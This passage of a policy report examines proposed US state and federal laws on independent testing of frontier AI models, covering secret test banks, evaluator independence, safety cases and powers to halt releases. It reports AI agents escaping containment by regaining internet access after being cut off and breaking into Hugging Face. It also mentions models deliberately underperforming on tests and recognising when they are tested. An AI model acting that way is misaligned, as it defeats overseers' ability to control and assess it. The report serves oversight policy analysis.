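| US Senate negotiators' bill | A federal power to block unsafe models | No text published by mid-September |

Two of these bills could expire in early January 2027. A committee of both Massachusetts chambers has been negotiating the state bill's text since 30 July, and the bill will die if the committee doesn't agree by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as under deliberation, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January. The Great American AI Act's testing requirement would apply to large frontier developers, according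 to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

### Keeping the questions secret

A developer can train its model on any question it has seen, which raises the score without making the model safer in other conversations. Keeping the questions secret prevents this only until the developer sees them in a test. Suppose a regulator has a bank of 2,000 questions and draws 200 at random for each test. A developer that records every question will have about 65 per cent of the bank after ten tests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it trains its model on those questions, and the model then answers all of them safely and 70 per cent of new ones, its next score will be about 90 per cent.

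The regulator can limit how much models train on the test questions by retiring old questions and adding new ones for each round of testing. New questions also help expose this training, because a model that scores 90 per cent on old questions and 70 per cent on equally hard new ones has probably trained on the old ones.

Another option is to publish all the possible tests and keep only the choice among them secret. If IIHS had tossed a coin to decide which side of each car to crash, Toyota would have had good reason to strengthen both sides of the RAV4 at the same time.

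Executive Order 14409 goes furthest towards secrecy, with classified tests of models' hacking ability that hardly anyone can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

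Keeping test questions secret also doesn't make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2, so the questions still need to look realistic.

### Evaluators approved by the state

California has begun to regulate the people who test AI. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire an evaluator.

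The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment offered the day before the Senate passed its bill, would require evaluators to assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the developer's models could automate AI research. Evaluators would get access to the most capable models and to unredacted documents, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish their own report, including whether they disagree with the developer's risk assessment and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

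An Illinois audit will cover much less than a Massachusetts evaluation would. The hypothetical company whose model refused 150 of 200 questions about pathogens and scored 20 per cent would probably pass the Illinois audit. An evaluator in Massachusetts would have to judge the rigour of the company's method, and could report that the score was a poor measure of the model's knowledge of pathogens.

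The developer would still choose the evaluator and usually pay it, which creates a conflict of interest. The amendment tries to limit this. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, their fee cannot depend on the result, and they must disclose to the state's attorney general their funding and any other recent work for the developer. The attorney general must also look for public or pooled funding and may publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding real risks. The ratings could also draw on feedback from developers, which might let a developer punish a harsh evaluator.

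The first evaluators might also start work before anyone had defined what qualifies them. The evaluations could begin in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to produce the plan that includes standards for evaluators.

*Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, in The Information, reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over the proposed evaluations every four months. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports OpenAI's warning that the state's plans would cause confusion. The burden could be substantial, since three evaluations a year, at the EU code's suggested 20 business days each, would take up about a quarter of the working year. The amendment lets a developer divide the work among several evaluators, but unlike the EU code, it does not exempt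 models that have not changed. Adding that exemption would remove much of the repetition.

### Evaluators inside the company

California's AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. This addresses a weakness of tests at release, which come too late for models that a company uses only internally. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

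The bill would cover more companies than SB 53. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whatever their revenue, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could no longer avoid them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, and treats recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that makes later AI systems more capable) as a catastrophic risk.

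The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an embedded evaluator might help. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May 2026. OpenAI cut them off, but they regained access by 8 July. With an outside evaluation every 120 days, the chance of one starting in those 43 days would have been about 36 per cent, and the evaluator might have examined only the models, not the servers they ran on. An evaluator working inside the company could have seen the alert of 27 June and had 11 days to object before the agents got back online.

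OpenAI's own staff saw that alert too, and advised that the test did not need to stop. An outside evaluator has no bonus that depends on the launch date, but may still come to share the judgement of colleagues they see every day, or soften a report to keep their cooperation. The state could reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies every year or two and having them report to an official outside the company, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how a company's systems work.

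Embedded evaluators would also learn a company's trade secrets and details of its AI systems' dangerous abilities, so the company could reasonably fear leaks, especially if evaluators later work for a rival. Confidentiality rules and a waiting period before joining a rival would help, but they would make the job less attractive to the few people qualified to do it.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

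An independent evaluator can still run a test that proves little. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind each evaluation, explain why they hold, and submit the explanation to outside experts. For tests of an existing model, they identify three main assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Can a developer justify it? |
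|---|---|---|
| The testers have considered every route to harm | The model finds a route that no person thought of | Perhaps for misuse by people, but much harder for a model acting by itself |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous one | It cannot find new software flaws, but breaks in with a password it found online | Perhaps for misuse, but it is unclear how for a model acting by itself |
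| The testers have drawn out the model's full ability | The model deliberately underperforms | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have better access than users, but it is unclear how for a model acting by itself |

Testers can plan for people who misuse a model by consulting experts on what such people know and can do, and by giving themselves advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without refusals. Neither method helps much in judging what a model might do on its own initiative, so that is harder to plan for.

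Developers also use tests to predict the dangers of future models, which requires seven more assumptions. One is that a warning sign will appear early enough for testers to catch it. Suppose a model shows a warning sign during training and becomes dangerous once the computing power has doubled. A developer that tests each time the computing power has grown fourfold has only an even chance of running a test between those two points. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between warning sign and danger will be, or whether there will be one.

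Small doubts about each assumption add up. If each assumption has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that the first three all hold is about 73 per cent, and the chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all ten, a developer would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each.

Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions. They say nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions for models that act by themselves. Applying the rule strictly would therefore stop work on frontier models. Lawmakers who want that could vote directly for a moratorium. According to Mowshowitz, another Californian bill introduced on 7 December, SB 11, would impose one.

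The duty to declare assumptions would be useful even without an automatic halt. The company with the pathogen test would have to argue in public that a model's refusals did not hide its knowledge, and an expert could quickly reject that argument. A regulator could then require a new test, or a larger safety margin if no good test existed. Developers would have to withhold some details from the public, since a list of overlooked routes to harm could help an attacker, but the outside experts could still read them.

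### Arguing a full safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It goes beyond a list of assumptions because the developer has to connect every test result to a conclusion about safety. For example, to argue that a chatbot will not help a beginner make a nerve agent, a developer could show that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its safeguards work and nobody can steal its weights. When a researcher later publishes a new jailbreak, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed.

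Some existing and proposed rules come close to this. The EU code requires developers to justify accepting a model's risks and to describe what would undermine that justification. The Massachusetts Senate amendment requires a public risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence and reasoning "to allow a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". The report must cover released models and any internal models that are materially more capable than anything the developer has released.

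Safety cases can become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems' safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems had left many hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without checking it properly.

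An AI company that has released ten models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake and assume that the next will be safe too. But if every release carries the same risk, ten releases without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of up to 26 per cent per release.

Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones written by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The quality of a safety case also depends on who checks it. METR's reviewers found faults in Anthropic's argument about automated research because they examined the evidence and were free to disagree. A law that requires a safety case should therefore also provide for a critical reviewer with enough time and access to do the same.

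### Rules that change after an incident

AB 1 is a response to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report. The bill would extend the reporting duty to loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Developers would have to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI announced its models' involvement the day after discovering it. A wider duty could have mattered much more if it had covered the events of late June, when agents took control of an OpenAI server but had not yet broken into another company.

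Legislation responds slowly to incidents. If AB 1 passes on California's usual timetable, it will take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the break-in. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in 2025 that SB 53 "lacks updateability", and argued that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards. An agency could turn the best methods companies already use into minimum requirements without waiting for a new statute.

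Flexible rules have their own problems, as Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. An agency that can keep revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most technical knowledge. Consulting the public and giving written reasons for its decisions protect against this, but they take time. Definitions can take even longer. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

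As a compromise, the law could let an agency issue a temporary rule soon after an incident. The rule would expire after a year unless the agency confirmed it through the full procedure. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, such a rule could have required developers to monitor agents during every hacking test. OpenAI adopted that practice voluntarily, but a rule would have applied to its competitors too.

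### Who would do the testing, and who would pay?

All these designs need people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. Few such people exist, and public teams can be small. The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 staff in July.

Khan questions whether the United States needs a new industry of private evaluators. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to organise, could use classified information about weapons, and would not depend on fees from the companies. They could have too much work if companies released more models or the law covered more internal ones, so Khan thinks a mix of public and private testers is reasonable.

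Hiring staff is a bigger obstacle than funding. The draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Khan notes that running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, whereas experts can earn far more in industry. Many of the best candidates will have worked for the companies they would be testing, and may want to return. The testing body therefore needs rules on conflicts of interest, but rules that are too strict could leave it with no suitable applicants.

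Private evaluators face a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose one earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If a harsh report halves the chance of keeping it, the report costs the evaluator about $5 million in expected revenue. Banning fees that depend on the result would not remove this incentive, because the loss comes from future contracts. If the state chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all large developers, a harsh report would cost them nothing. New York already charges developers for the office that will administer its law, so such a levy would not be a big change.

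### Can a bad result stop a release?

A good test has limited value if a developer can ignore the result. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the necessary expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

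Khan thinks this combination is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, since publishing a warning does not prevent a release and suing a company afterwards does not undo the harm. The deadline further weakens the requirement when CAISI is busiest. Suppose five developers each release four models a year that need an evaluation, and CAISI has two teams that each take a month per model. The teams can handle 24 models a year, more than the 20 they expect. But if three developers finish models in the same month, CAISI can evaluate only two in time, and the third is released without an evaluation. Competing companies often release models close together, so this could happen regularly. Khan suggests either matching the funding to the workload or giving CAISI a limited extension when it is late.

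Several proposals would allow a government to stop a model:

- **Anthropic's framework**, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, as Khan reports.
- **The US Senate negotiators' bill** would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.
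- **AB 1** would let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release by emergency order, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Neither the Massachusetts amendment nor New York's RAISE Act gives evaluators that power. However, the version of the RAISE Act that Americans for Responsible Innovation described in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

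The argument against giving officials the power to block models is that they can be wrong, or can use it against companies they dislike. They can be wrong even with a good test. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones pass test B. A model that fails has only a 44 per cent chance of being dangerous, so a permanent ban on that evidence would usually be a mistake.

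A temporary stop is easier to defend. The developer would lose a few weeks of sales, and the government could give written reasons for the stop and let a court review them. Meanwhile, the failed model could take a second, independent test of the same quality. Another fail would raise the chance of danger to 84 per cent, and a pass would lower it to 21 per cent. Even 21 per cent might be far too high for a risk such as a biological attack, so the developer might need better safeguards or more evidence before release.

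Blocking a release would also do nothing about a model that a company never planned to release, like the prototype that carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. AB 1 covers this case because its emergency orders can stop training and internal use. But someone still has to notice the danger in time for an order to help, which is one reason to also have evaluators inside the company.

SB 27 would intervene earlier still, by limiting how fast companies develop models. Newsweek reports that developers would have to publish externally verified monthly figures on how they divide computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risks. The state could cap the share for frontier research, set a minimum for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The delay would give testers time to examine a model before it helped to build the next one.

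A minimum share is a crude target, however. A company could meet it by using a lot of computing power to run the same easy safety tests thousands of times, which would reveal nothing new. Someone would also have to decide whether work that makes a model both safer and more capable counts as research or as reducing risk. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but admits that a year earlier he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He reports that some OpenAI staff support both California bills, while one who likes AB 1 has doubts about caps on shares of computing power. Their views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

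### Could a federal law cancel the state tests?

For three years after it passed, the draft Great American AI Act would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that it could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements. The bill under negotiation in the US Senate would also override state AI laws, according to Stan, and the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests.

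Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. Without one, a large developer might face an annual audit in Illinois, evaluations every four months in Massachusetts and permanent evaluators in California, with much of the work repeated. Common federal tests could free scarce experts to look for new problems.

Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws immediately, but that CAISI would need years to develop the methods and find the assessors that OpenAI's blueprint depends on. In the meantime, developers might have no working test requirement. For instance, if a three-year override began in mid-2027 and covered the Illinois law, the audits due in 2028 could not start until mid-2030. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until a federal test for the same risk is ready.
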